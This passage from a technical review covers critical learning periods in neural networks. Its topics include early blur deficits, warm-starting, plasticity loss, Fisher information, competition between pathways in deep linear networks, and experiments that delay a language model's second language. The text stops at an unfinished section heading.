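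Using ResNet-18 and the same schedule, Pawlak first reproduced the damage from early blur, with accuracies about one percentage point lower than in the original. Pawlak then made the training steps larger by resetting the learning rate to 0.1 when the clean images arrived, and most of the gap disappeared. Higher restart rates gave better recovery. When the blur ended after 20 or 40 epochs, the scheduled rate was still 0.054 or 0.030, so restarting at 0.001 lowered it, and the network finished worse than if the schedule had continued.

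These results can be reconciled. At a constant low learning rate, a fresh network and a network trained on blurred images take steps of the same nominal size on the same clean images, and the fresh one ends up better. The difference must come from what the other network learned beforehand, since the learning-rate schedule doesn't favor early training. This is good evidence for an effect of experience but poor evidence that the harm is permanent. Achille and colleagues wrote that the network could not overcome the harm "no matter how much additional training is performed", but the additional training always used small steps.

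Pawlak's result shows that the effect isn't permanent in any strong sense, at least for this network and these images. It doesn't show that the falling learning rate caused the whole effect, because the constant-rate experiment's result still holds and the restart left a small gap. It also doesn't show how the network recovered. Large steps might let it add the missing detail to what it has already learned, or they might wipe out most of the early learning and let it start over, in which case it wouldn't really have overcome its early experience.

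Pawlak raises a related concern about early training in which only some classes are corrupted. The finished network tended to confuse those classes with the clean ones, even when its overall accuracy remained high. A restart changes weights throughout the network, so it is poorly targeted at a problem that affects only some classes. Pawlak concludes that restarts help less in these cases, but reports no comparison of networks trained with and without one.

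Even a constant learning rate may not be constant in effect. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, explain why. Many image networks, including those of Achille and colleagues, contain normalisation layers, which rescale the activity passing through them. In such a network, multiplying the weights by a constant leaves the output roughly unchanged. Suppose all the weights double. The loss now has half its former slope, so a step at the same learning rate is half as long, and it acts on weights that are twice as large. In proportion, the weights change by only a quarter as much. For ordinary gradient descent, the effective learning rate is therefore

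η / ‖θ‖²

where η is the nominal rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights grow as the network learns, learning slows down by itself.

Experience would create this timetable, much as in the experiential account, but the cause would be the size of the weights rather than their fit to the early material. Weight growth may not explain the constant-rate result, because Achille and colleagues trained their main network with weight decay, which limits that growth.

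### Starting with too few images

Early training can harm a network even when nothing is wrong with the images. Engineers who receive new data often save computation by continuing to train an existing network instead of starting again from random weights, which they call warm-starting. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks on half of a set of images until they had learned it, and then on the whole set. These networks fitted the training images as well as networks trained on everything from the start, but they did worse on new ones. An 18-layer ResNet trained with the Adam optimizer reached 74.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after a warm start and 78.0% from scratch. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached 35.0% after a warm start and 41.4% from scratch.

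The two halves were random samples of the same photographs, so early training did not mislead the network about images in general. A few epochs on the first half were enough to harm the network. Logistic regression, a much simpler method whose loss has no separate local minima, was barely affected. All the networks in this comparison trained at a constant learning rate of 0.001, so a decreasing learning rate cannot explain the harm either.

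Ash and Adams found higher learning rates that closed the gap, but the networks then took about as long to train as networks starting from scratch. Their final weights also had little correlation with their weights from the first round, so the networks seem to have recovered largely by forgetting what they had learned in that round. This makes the "starting over" reading of Pawlak's restart more plausible, though Pawlak did not measure how much of the early learning survived.

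Forgetting everything turned out not to be necessary. Ash and Adams proposed a method called "shrink and perturb", which changes each weight before the new round of training:

new weight = λ × old weight + a little random noise

With λ at 0.6, a network that received CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 images matched the accuracy of one retrained from scratch each time, and trained much faster. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident but changes few of its answers. After an ordinary warm start, unfamiliar images produce much larger corrections than familiar ones and dominate training. Ash and Adams think shrinking helps because a network that is less confident about the familiar images makes larger corrections for them too, which restores the balance between the two groups.

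Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, suggested a different explanation. Early in training, large, noisy steps move a network between possible solutions until it settles in a broad valley of the loss, and broad valleys tend to go with good performance on new images. A network that has already trained on similar images ignores much of their irrelevant variation, so its steps are less noisy, it explores less, and it settles in a narrower valley. If this is right, larger steps should help, and raising the learning rate tenfold for the second round did shrink the gap substantially. Making the network wider or deeper did not remove the gap, so a shortage of capacity is an unlikely cause.

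Pawlak argues that warm-starting is a kind of deficit. Pawlak repeated the blur experiment with a small sample of clean images in place of the blurred ones, again followed by 160 epochs on the full set. The longer the network trained on the sample, the lower its final accuracy, and smaller samples reduced accuracy more. With 1,000 images (2% of the training set), accuracy fell more than with any of the corruptions. Resetting the learning rate eliminated this drop.

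The two share a design and a remedy, so it is reasonable to treat them together, as Lyle and colleagues do under the name "primacy bias". They trained networks on 10%, 50% or all of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the whole set for another 70. When they raised the learning rate again for the second stage and kept the weights from growing, final accuracy no longer depended on the size of the first sample. They could also automate the timing by raising the rate whenever a test detected a sudden change in the loss.

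But early blur and warm-starting may damage the network differently. Berariu and colleagues closed the warm-start gap only by resetting all but the first few layers, whereas early blur leaves the first layer without filters for fine detail. In addition, Pawlak varied how long the network trained on the small sample, but not when. To show an early-deficit effect in the strict sense, someone would have to restrict the network to the same 1,000 images for a fixed stretch late in training and find that this does less harm than it does early on.

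### Finding where the period ends

Locating a critical period normally takes many complete training runs. Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, tried to detect its end automatically during a single run. They tracked how far the network's weights had turned away from their random starting values, using the cosine distance,

1 − (θ<sub>0</sub> · θ<sub>*i*</sub>) / (‖θ<sub>0</sub>‖ ‖θ<sub>*i*</sub>‖)

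where θ<sub>0</sub> is the list of all the starting weights and θ<sub>*i*</sub> the list at epoch *i*. The distance is zero when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. It rises steeply at first and then flattens. Fukase and colleagues rescaled both axes of this curve, fitted a straight line to each stretch of five epochs, and declared the period over when the slope of the line fell below 45 degrees.

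They tested the rule on a 32-layer ResNet. Each epoch used three randomly altered copies of every CIFAR-10 image, which improves accuracy but takes about three times as long. They trained 200 versions, each dropping the extra copies at a different epoch, and judged epoch 24 to be the best compromise between accuracy and training time. The 45-degree rule also gave epoch 24. The learning rate in these runs stayed constant until epoch 100, so a change in the learning rate did not end the critical period.

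Fukase and colleagues use "critical period" for the stage in which extra training material still helps, whereas Achille and colleagues measured the stage in which bad material does lasting harm. The two might coincide, but this experiment did not test for that. The closeness of epoch 24 to the peak at epoch 30 is weak evidence that they do, because the networks and training schedules differed. The cut-off was also partly a way to save training time, since continuing the extra copies to epoch 60 produced slightly better networks. And because almost any curve that climbs steeply and then flattens will pass through 45 degrees, the rule will usually select an epoch whether or not anything important happens there. On five image collections, it did cut the training time of a 50-layer ResNet by between 49% and 66%, with effects on accuracy ranging from a loss of 2.4 percentage points to a gain of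 one.

### Plasticity loss over long training

Much of the current research on this subject appears under the heading of continual learning, which tries to train a network on a long succession of tasks. Researchers in that field have found that networks can gradually become worse at learning anything new, which they call loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, which doesn't necessarily stop a network from learning something new.

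*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) gave the best-known demonstration. Its networks learned to tell apart one pair of image classes after another, such as cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. On early pairs, they reached up to 88% accuracy on new images. By the 2,000th pair, they did about as well as a simple linear classifier or worse at every learning rate tested, even though the later pairs were no harder than the early ones. In another test, a network received CIFAR-100 five classes at a time. Earlier learning helped it until it had 40 classes, but with all 100 it was 5% less accurate than a network trained on them from scratch.

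Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline by resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values at every step, so that a small part of the network was always newly initialised. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases.

In both plasticity loss and the blur effect, early training impairs later training, but on different timescales. Sensitivity to blur peaked within the first few dozen epochs of a single task, while the networks in the ImageNet experiment declined over hundreds or thousands of tasks. The difference is smaller in some settings. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that simulated robots learning to run or walk from noisy observations lost most plasticity very early in training.

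Papers from the past year or so offer explanations for these symptoms. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) gives a mathematical account in which early tasks can drive the weights into states that provably persist. Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations*, describe a process that resembles what happened to the committed unit in the small simulations. Many networks use a response curve called ReLU, which outputs a unit's total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The curve is flat below zero, so no learning signal gets through there. Nakatsuka and Kubo found that learning one task creates a push that lowers the units' average input when the task next changes. As a unit's total input falls below zero more often, the unit adapts more slowly.

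Nakatsuka and Kubo also tested the last link. In networks that had already lost plasticity, they restored the slopes from early in training without changing the units' activity or the network's answers at the moment of the swap. Accuracy while learning the next task rose by 21 to 76 percentage points. Giving a healthy network the degraded slopes lowered it by 6 to 68 points. Adjusting the learning rate to match the size of the restored network's updates did not bring the same benefit, so small updates were not the only problem. This mechanism cannot fully explain the effects of early blur, because in that case the signal reaching the first layer showed no sign of shrinking. Nakatsuka and Kubo also report that the mechanism does not extend to a small language model in which all tasks share the same word representations.

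Plasticity loss also depends on how suddenly the tasks change. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) blended each task into the next, for example by slowly mixing in the new images or labels, and found that networks stayed plastic for longer. Most earlier experiments switched tasks abruptly and may exaggerate the problem. But when Berariu and colleagues moved gradually from half of CIFAR-10 to the whole set, the warm-start gap remained.

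*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) is the work closest to language. It trained text models with between 5 million and 314 million weights (not counting the table that stores word representations) on eight languages in turn, from English to Russian. The models trained on each language for 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then repeated the cycle with fresh text. After every cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its predictions improved, and discarded it. The learning rate was the same each time, with a new warm-up for every language, so the later attempts were not slowed by a decaying learning rate.

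This is nearly a test for an onset effect, because the amount of Vietnamese was constant and only the amount of earlier training varied. However, it measured speed of learning, not final proficiency. For the larger models, more training on other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn. The largest model improved by more than 1.5% on this measure before the trend reversed. The two smallest began to get worse right after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights began to get worse only after the seventh, or about 280 billion tokens.

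Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a power law to the point of reversal:

*T* = 1.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> × *P*<sup>0.83</sup>

Here *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training before the decline begins, and *P* is the number of weights. Doubling the number of weights multiplies *T* by about 1.8. By this formula, a model with a billion weights would begin to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens, but this extrapolates to more than three times the largest size tested.

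Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so the decline did not require sudden switches between languages. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues examined whether the cause was growth in the weights, units that had become nearly inactive, or attention heads (the parts of the model that relate words to one another) that had become too narrow or too diffuse. All three changed during training, but none matched the decline at every model size.

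## Mathematical accounts of why early training has lasting effects

The experiments with blurred images show that early training can have lasting effects on a network, but they don't explain how. Researchers have tried to explain this in two ways. Some measure how strongly a network's output depends on its weights, and treat changes in that quantity as a loss of plasticity. Others simplify the network until a few equations describe its learning, and trace the lasting effects to competition between parts of the network that could do the same job.

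### Information in the weights

A small change to one weight may alter a network's answers a good deal, while the same change to another makes almost no difference. Fisher information measures this sensitivity. Suppose a network with weights *w* gives label *y* the probability *p*<sub>*w*</sub>(*y*|*x*) for an image *x*. Nudging the weights by a small amount δ shifts the predicted probabilities by about

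½ δ<sup>T</sup>*F*δ

where *F*, the Fisher information matrix, has one row and one column for every weight. (The shift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.) For a network with a million weights, *F* has a trillion entries, so researchers usually compute only its trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal:

tr *F* = average of ‖∇<sub>*w*</sub> log *p*<sub>*w*</sub>(*y*|*x*)‖²

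To estimate the trace, a researcher gives the network an image and draws a label at random from the network's own predicted probabilities, rather than using the correct label. The researcher then calculates how steeply the log-probability of that label changes with each weight, squares these slopes and adds them up. The average of these sums over many images is the estimate.

The single sigmoid unit from the small simulations shows one reason why the trace can fall. If the unit gives "yes" the probability *o*, the slope of the log-probability with respect to its total input is 1 − *o* when the drawn label is "yes" and −*o* when it is "no". The average of the squares is

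*o*(1 − *o*)² + (1 − *o*)*o*² = *o*(1 − *o*)

This is the same factor that slowed learning in the committed unit, so growing confidence alone pushes Fisher information down.

Achille and colleagues tracked the trace while a ResNet trained on clear images. The trace rose steeply at first, then fell once accuracy began to level off, even though accuracy was still improving slowly. They compare this to the macaque visual cortex, where the density of connections between neurons also rises quickly during development and then declines.

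They then compared this curve with the one for sensitivity to blur at different points in training. After a simple rescaling, the two curves matched closely. The way they were measured doesn't guarantee this match, because the trace came from a network that was never trained on blurred images, while the sensitivity came from the final accuracy of networks that were.

The trace can also be computed separately for each layer. In a network trained on clear images, the middle layers had the largest share of the Fisher information. When the images stayed blurred until epoch 100, the upper layers had the largest share, and this barely changed after the network switched to clear images. Blur destroys the small and medium-sized detail that the middle layers normally process, leaving the upper layers only the overall shape. If the blur ended sooner, some of the information moved back to the middle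 layers. Turning the images upside down, which does no lasting harm, did not change the distribution. Achille and colleagues call a network's ability to redistribute information among its layers "information plasticity", and they argue that the critical period ends when the network loses it.

Early blur left the first layer without filters for fine detail, but the measure misses this because the lowest layers' share hardly changed.

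Fisher information also approximates the curvature of the loss, which leads Achille and colleagues to suggest that the network passes through a narrow, sharply curved bottleneck early in training, then enters a broad valley. In this picture, if the images change after that, the network is stuck in a valley that is wrong for the new images. This is an interpretation of the curves, and they don't derive it from the equations of learning.

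### A correlation without a settled cause

Sensitivity to blur and Fisher information both peak at about the time accuracy is improving fastest, so the rate of improvement might predict sensitivity just as well as Fisher information does. Achille and colleagues ruled out one other possible predictor, the slopes of the ordinary loss, which depend on the correct labels and showed no clear trend during training. To show that Fisher information causes the sensitivity, researchers would have to raise or lower Fisher information without changing the images, and then check whether blur did more or less harm.

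In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) found that weight decay has a critical period early in training. They switched it on or off at different points in training. A ResNet trained with weight decay throughout misclassified about 5% of new CIFAR-10 images. Starting weight decay at epoch 50 raised the error to about 7%, but removing it after epoch 100 did not increase the error. Applying weight decay only during the first 50 epochs improved accuracy by 1.92 percentage points, while applying it only during the next 50 improved accuracy by 0.24.

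In these networks, weight decay raised the peak of the Fisher trace, and networks with a higher peak ended up more accurate. The correlation with accuracy was 0.92 for the peak trace and 0.29, which was not statistically significant, for the trace at the end of training. In the blur experiments, by contrast, the damaged networks had the higher trace. Golatkar and colleagues suggest that a trace that is too high or too low may be harmful. They may be right, but the trace doesn't explain either result until someone can say in advance how high is too high.

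Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*, came closer to a causal test by adding a term to the loss that penalizes the trace. They mostly studied networks whose learning rate was 10 to 30 times too low. The trace rises sharply early in training in these networks, and they do poorly on new images. One small image network reached 76.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the best learning rate and 71.3% at the low one. With the penalty, it reached 79.7% at the low rate. Introducing the penalty later in training closed much less of the gap.

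Penalizing Fisher information early in training improves the final network, but the improvement may come from something else the penalty changes. Jastrzębski and colleagues varied the learning rate and never blurred the images, so they did not test the link to early deficits. Fisher information is still a useful guide to which weights a network relies on. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) uses it to identify those weights and protects them with a training penalty.

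### Two inputs, one of them blurred

The competition account starts from the fact that the closed eye in the kitten experiments competed with an open one. The original blur study had no competing input. Michael Kleinman, Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto added one in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*. They split each CIFAR-10 photograph into a left and a right part and gave each part its own pathway through the early layers. The network then added the pathways' outputs together and processed the sum in shared layers. They first trained the network with the right part blurred, then for 180 epochs with both parts clear.

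They wanted to know which side each unit in the last layer depended on. For each unit, they held one part of the image fixed while varying the other, and then did the reverse. If *V*<sub>L</sub> is the variance in the unit's activity when only the left part varies, and *V*<sub>R</sub> the variance when only the right part does, the unit's score is

(*V*<sub>L</sub> − *V*<sub>R</sub>) / (*V*<sub>L</sub> + *V*<sub>R</sub>)

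A unit that responds only to the left part scores 1, one that responds only to the right part scores −1, and one that responds equally to both scores 0.

After normal training, most units scored near 0. When the right part had been blurred for a long time early in training, they responded almost entirely to the left part, even after 180 epochs with the right part clear. Cells in Wiesel and Hubel's deprived kittens had shifted similarly towards the open eye. The network's accuracy fell less than the shift in its units might suggest, because half a photograph is often enough to recognise a ship or a cat.

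A deficit without blur also had a lasting effect. In another experiment both sides were clear, but during the deficit they came from different photographs, and the correct answer was the class of one of them, chosen at random. Each unit ended up responding to only one side. Monkeys with a squint, whose eyes point in different directions, develop similar cells.

A third experiment trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to recognise 400 types of human action from two frames of a video. For a fixed period, starting at different points in training, the two frames came from unrelated videos. This deficit lowered final accuracy by up to 20% when it came at the most sensitive stage. Since the deficit's timing varied but its length did not, this is an early-deficit effect in the strict sense.

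The harm largely disappeared when the network first learned to fill in missing patches of each frame with the help of the other frame, and then learned to name the action. Kleinman and his co-authors think this works because one frame is often the best source for what is missing in the other, so the network learns to combine them. Language models also spend most of their training predicting missing parts of their input, so they might resist early deficits better than networks that learn from labels. However, the experiment did not test any text models.

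### Why an early lead grows

Researchers use deep linear networks to find out where the competition comes from. Each layer in these networks multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies no nonlinear activation function, so the whole network can compute nothing that a single layer couldn't. Learning is still complicated, because the effect of changing a weight in one layer depends on the weights in all the others. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli worked out the equations for how these networks learn in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013).

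These equations split a task into independent patterns. If the task is to link living things to their properties, one pattern might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. The strength of each pattern in the data is called its singular value. Training strengthens each pattern in the network until it matches that value, and the network learns the strongest patterns first.

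*Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways* (Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice) extended the analysis to networks with parallel pathways whose outputs are added together. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) then used this model to study early deficits.

To derive the main result, consider a single pattern with strength *S* in the data. Pathways A and B carry it with strengths *K*<sub>A</sub> and *K*<sub>B</sub>, so the remaining error is *S* − *K*<sub>A</sub> − *K*<sub>B</sub>. If a pathway has *D* balanced layers, meaning that each carries the pattern with the same strength *w*, its overall strength is the product of the layer strengths, *K* = *w*<sup>*D*</sup>.

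A small change in one layer changes *K* by that amount times *w*<sup>*D*−1</sup>, the product of the other layers. If the loss is half the squared error, gradient descent therefore changes each layer at the rate *w*<sup>*D*−1</sup> × error. That change in turn affects *K* by another factor of *w*<sup>*D*−1</sup>. Adding up the contributions of all *D* layers gives *D* × *w*<sup>2*D*−2</sup> × error. Since *w* = *K*<sup>1/*D*</sup>, this is

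d*K*/d*t* = *D* × *K*<sup>2−2/*D*</sup> × (*S* − *K*<sub>A</sub> − *K*<sub>B</sub>)

The error is the same for both pathways, so with equal depth only the factor *K*<sup>2−2/*D*</sup> can make one grow faster than the other.

Suppose the two pathways must jointly reach a strength of 10, and A starts at 0.1 and B at 0.01. With one layer each, the exponent is 0 and the factor is always 1. Both pathways grow by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 0.09. They end at 5.045 and 4.955, which means A's tenfold head start has almost no effect on the final split.

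With two layers the exponent is 1, so each pathway grows in proportion to its own strength. Both grow by the same percentage, so A stays ten times as strong as B. A ends at 10 × 10/11, or about 9.09, and B at about 0.91.

With three layers the exponent is 4/3, and the stronger pathway grows faster even in proportion to its size. Dividing one growth equation by the other removes the error and the time:

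d*K*<sub>A</sub>/d*K*<sub>B</sub> = (*K*<sub>A</sub>/*K*<sub>B</sub>)<sup>4/3</sup>

Integrating this shows that *K*<sub>B</sub><sup>−1/3</sup> − *K*<sub>A</sub><sup>−1/3</sup> stays constant. Its initial value is 4.642 − 2.154, or about 2.49. Since the two strengths must add up to 10 at the end, A must end at about 9.96 and B at about 0.04.

| Layers in each pathway | Exponent of *K* | What stays constant | Final strength of A | Final strength of B |
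|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | *K*<sub>A</sub> − *K*<sub>B</sub> | 5.045 | 4.955 |
| 2 | 1 | *K*<sub>A</sub> / *K*<sub>B</sub> | 9.09 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 4/3 | *K*<sub>B</sub><sup>−1/3</sup> − *K*<sub>A</sub><sup>−1/3</sup> | 9.96 | 0.04 |
| Very many | 2 | 1/*K*<sub>B</sub> − 1/*K*<sub>A</sub> | 9.99 | 0.01 |

This is almost the opposite of the small simulations, where the committed unit learned slowly because it had already learned a lot. Here the pathway that has learned a lot learns fastest. The other falls behind because its own weak layers shrink its learning signal, and because the strong pathway reduces the error that drives growth in both.

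The exact figures depend on the assumption of balanced layers. Shi and colleagues instead started the last layer of each pathway with weights near zero. In their simulations, two-layer pathways shared the patterns roughly evenly, but by seven layers each of the strongest patterns was almost entirely in one pathway. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (2025) applies similar equations to a network with one hidden unit per pathway, and finds that an imbalance in the starting weights can be enough to make the pathways specialise.

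AlexNet, an early and influential image network, developed specialized pathways by accident. Its designers split it into two pathways so that it would fit on two graphics processors, and one came to deal mostly with colour and the other with texture.

### Simulated eye closure

Closing one eye gives the other eye's pathway a large head start. Kleinman and colleagues simulated this closure by freezing the weights of one pathway for part of training.

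Suppose both pathways start at 0.01 and B is frozen until A reaches 5. According to the growth equation, if each pathway has one layer, they then share the remaining growth equally, and A ends at about 7.5 and B at about 2.5. With three layers each, A ends at 9.99 and B at 0.01, so B learns almost nothing even though it is open for the second half of the learning. If B stays frozen until A has learned the whole pattern, B never learns it at any depth, because no error remains. Freezing B after both pathways have reached 5 has no effect, for the same reason.

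The full simulation used pathways with four layers and a constant learning rate. The task linked eight items to fifteen properties. Kleinman and colleagues blocked pathway B for 150 epochs, starting at different points in training. When the block began at the start of training, pathway A learned every pattern. When it began at epoch 400, both pathways had already learned the four strongest patterns, and only the four weaker ones ended up in A alone. A block from epoch 750 made almost no difference. Each pattern therefore had its own critical period, which ended when the network had learned that pattern. Networks with two common nonlinear activation functions gave similar results, so the effect isn't limited to linear networks.

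Kleinman and colleagues also simulated an experiment that R. W. Guillery published in 1972. Guillery closed one eye of an animal and damaged a small patch of the retina in the open eye. The deprived eye later took over only the part of the visual field that the damaged patch had served. In the simulation, they permanently removed the second-strongest pattern from pathway A and blocked pathway B for the first 200 epochs. Once B could learn again, it learned only the missing pattern. Disuse can't explain this, because B had been blocked equally for every pattern.

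The simulated closure didn't make the network's answers any worse, because the sum was correct whichever pathway carried a pattern. The harm would show only in a test of pathway B alone, like Wiesel and Hubel's tests of a kitten's deprived eye. The model therefore explains blindness in one eye better than the loss of accuracy after blur. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* describes an even simpler linear model, in which removing one input delayed the learning of another but the network eventually recovered completely. The paper attributes the permanent harm in its image networks to their response curves, which make the loss more irregular and a bad arrangement harder to leave.

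The network also did not lose its general ability to learn. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes the plasticity loss that affects a whole network after many tasks from an effect that researchers create by impairing one half of a linear network while the other half compensates.

The growth equation also assumes extremely small training steps. Kim and Lee (2026) proved in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* that larger steps can reverse its result. When one pathway carries a whole pattern, the loss curves steeply around that solution, with a curvature of *D* × *S*<sup>2−2/*D*</sup>. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the curvature there is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In the three-layer example, the curvature is about 65, so η must be below about 0.031. At a slightly higher rate, one pathway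 first takes over as before. Then the strengths overshoot and oscillate, and each oscillation moves some strength from the dominant pathway to the weak one.

The transfer stops when the curvature has fallen far enough. Sharing a pattern equally between two pathways multiplies the curvature by 2<sup>2/*D*−1</sup>, where *D* is the number of layers. This factor is 0.79 for three layers and 0.54 for twenty. Kim and Lee saw the same rebalancing in a small network with response curves. The rebalancing may help explain why Pawlak's higher learning rate repaired most of the damage from early blur, although Kim and Lee did not study early deficits.

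### Pretraining that damages a later task

The pathway model always ends up with the right answers, so it can't show how early training might make a network generalise badly. To study this, Kleinman and colleagues used matrix completion, the problem of filling in the missing entries of a table. For example, a film site might use a few ratings from each customer to predict the rest.

The gaps can be filled only if the table is simple in some way. The usual measure of simplicity is rank, the number of independent patterns needed to build the table. For example, a table might have 1 and 2 in its top row, and 2 and an unknown number in its bottom row. If the table has rank 1, the bottom row must be a multiple of the top row, so the missing number is 4. If it has rank 2, the missing number could be any number except 4.

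A deep linear network can represent the table as the product of its weight matrices. When it starts from small weights, the strength of each pattern follows the same growth law as the pathways did, so a few strong patterns grow quickly and the rest stay near zero. The network therefore tends to find a low-rank table, as the problem requires. A single-layer network has no such tendency because it adjusts each known entry separately and never changes the unknown ones.

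Kleinman and colleagues used 100-by-100 tables and usually gave the network 2,000 of the 10,000 entries. They trained it on one table for varying lengths of time and then on a second for 30,000 epochs, at a constant learning rate. Because training on the second table was always the same, any harm from starting it later would be an onset effect.

Whether the first task did harm depended on how it related to the second. Training first on a table of rank 10 made a three-layer network worse at completing a table of rank 5, but training first on a table of rank 2, or on a different table of rank 5, did no harm. The network learned extra patterns from the rank-10 table and could use them to fit the known entries of the new one. Once it had fitted those entries, no error remained to push training to remove the extra patterns, so its guesses for the unknown entries were poor. In the small example,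 such a network would fit the 1 and both 2s perfectly but put something other than 4 in the corner.

The length of pretraining mattered because the network took time to learn patterns. If the task changed within about the first 10,000 epochs, the network had learned few of the rank-10 patterns and still found a simple solution. After longer pretraining, it no longer found one.

Pretraining harmed deeper networks more, although they also performed better without it. The error on the unknown entries without pretraining was 0.795 for one layer, 0.053 for two and 0.0001 for three. Pretraining didn't affect the single-layer network, because that network couldn't recover the missing entries anyway.

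Pretraining did no lasting harm when the second task had 3,000 or 4,000 known entries instead of 2,000. Fewer wrong tables fit that many entries, so reducing the error removed the extra patterns and left the network with exactly five.

Pretraining could also do harm when the table stayed the same. In another experiment, two-layer and three-layer networks trained first on 1,000 of the known entries and later on all 1,500 did worse than networks trained on all 1,500 from the start. This closely resembles the warm-start problem that Ash and Adams found in image networks, and here neither blurred images nor a falling learning rate can be the cause.

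### From simple models to a second language

These models are much simpler than a system that learns language. The equations describe networks without nonlinear activation functions, and usually assume very small learning steps and starting weights chosen to simplify the math. The tables have 10,000 entries and a few patterns, while a language has a vast number of regularities, many of which depend on context. Nobody has derived comparable equations for a large transformer.

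Network width could also change the result. Shi and colleagues found that in infinitely wide networks the pathways share every pattern equally, because the random differences that would give one pathway a lead disappear. But width doesn't remove a lead that comes from experience. Kleinman and colleagues started many of their closure simulations from weights like those of a very wide network, and early closure still had a lasting effect.

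With these reservations, the theory makes some predictions about a late second language (L2). The closed pathway failed to recover because the competing pathway had left no error for it to learn from. A network that has mastered English still predicts French badly, so French text produces plenty of error, and competition between pathways gives little reason to expect an onset effect. If anything, a late L2 should be learned quickly at first, because patterns that the two languages share are already strong when French training begins, and strong patterns grow fastest.

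Matrix completion suggests that an onset effect could still occur, but only if training on the first language (L1) leaves patterns that fit the available second-language (L2) text but generalise wrongly, and there is too little L2 text to correct them. The effect should grow with longer L1 training and in deeper networks. It should shrink with more L2 text, and most experiments on language models supply a lot of text. An experimenter could test this by varying model depth and the amount of L2 text separately.

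One prediction fits people poorly. In the tables, moving from fewer patterns to more did no harm, though the reverse did. If a grammatical distinction resembles an extra pattern, people whose first language has no articles should have no special difficulty with English ones, but they are well known to struggle with them. The comparison between rank and grammar is loose, but it doesn't support the idea that the same mechanism operates in both cases.

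The models also predict severe attrition. When the second table had enough known entries, training on it removed the extra patterns learned from the first, because nothing in the equations preserves old knowledge that no longer reduces the error. A network that stops receiving L1 text should therefore lose its L1, no matter how long it trained on that language.

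## Delaying the second language in text models

A language model that starts its second language late generally learns it at least as well as a model trained on both languages from the start. It also quickly forgets its first language once training no longer includes text in that language. The simple mathematical models gave reason to expect both results, but both differ from what happens to most people.

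*Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models* (Oba, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) reported an early sign of this. Small models, with 18 million weights, first trained on about 100 million words of French, German, Russian or Japanese as their first language (L1). They then trained on English sentences, with L1 sentences alongside them in every other epoch. Control models skipped the L1 stage. On a minimal-pair test of English grammar, the L1 stage raised the average score by 5.3 percentage points for French, 5.2 for German, 1.5 for Japanese and 0.7 for Russian.

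Starting with German helped with some parts of English grammar but lowered accuracy on irregular verb forms by 11.5 points. Oba and colleagues point out that irregular forms cannot be predicted from another language, but that explains a lack of improvement better than a drop in accuracy. The drop looks more like the trouble the small reading networks had with *pint*.

These models learned poorly, though, with average scores between 52.8% and 61.1% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Much of the improvement came only after dozens of passes through the same English text. Constantinescu and colleagues also object that combining L1 and L2 sentences in one input makes the L2 easier in a way no human learner experiences.

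### The training schedules

Constantinescu and colleagues kept the two languages apart and fixed the amount of L2 practice. They used two standard models of similar size: GPT-2 (137 million weights), which predicts the next token from those before it, and RoBERTa (125 million), which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. English was the L2, and the L1 was either German, a close relative of English, or Finnish, which is unrelated. The training data for each language was 600 million tokens of film and television subtitles, books and Wikipedia articles, or about 400 million words in English.

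The models trained for six epochs on each language, by which point learning had slowed down. With German as the L1, the schedules were:

| Schedule | What the model trains on | Epochs of English | Epochs of German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | One English collection, then a second one of the same size | 12 | 0 |
| Interleaved | German and English in alternation throughout | 6 | 6 |
| Sequential | German, then English | 6 | 6 |
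| Sequential-interleaved | German, then German and English in alternation | 6 | 12 |

If there is an onset effect, the model's English should be worse under the sequential schedule than under the interleaved one. The sequential schedule simulates the situation of an emigrant who loses all contact with L1, while the sequential-interleaved schedule simulates the more common case of someone who keeps using it. Only a fifth schedule deliberately changes the model's plasticity, using the EWC penalty to simulate maturation.

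Constantinescu and colleagues tested the models in English in three ways. The first was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts new text. They calculated it per character because the tokens differed between language pairs. For grammar they used BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and the same sentence with "herself". The third test, GLUE, combines tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions mean the same thing. Models get further training on each GLUE task before being tested on it, but get none for BLiMP.

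### How well the late learners did

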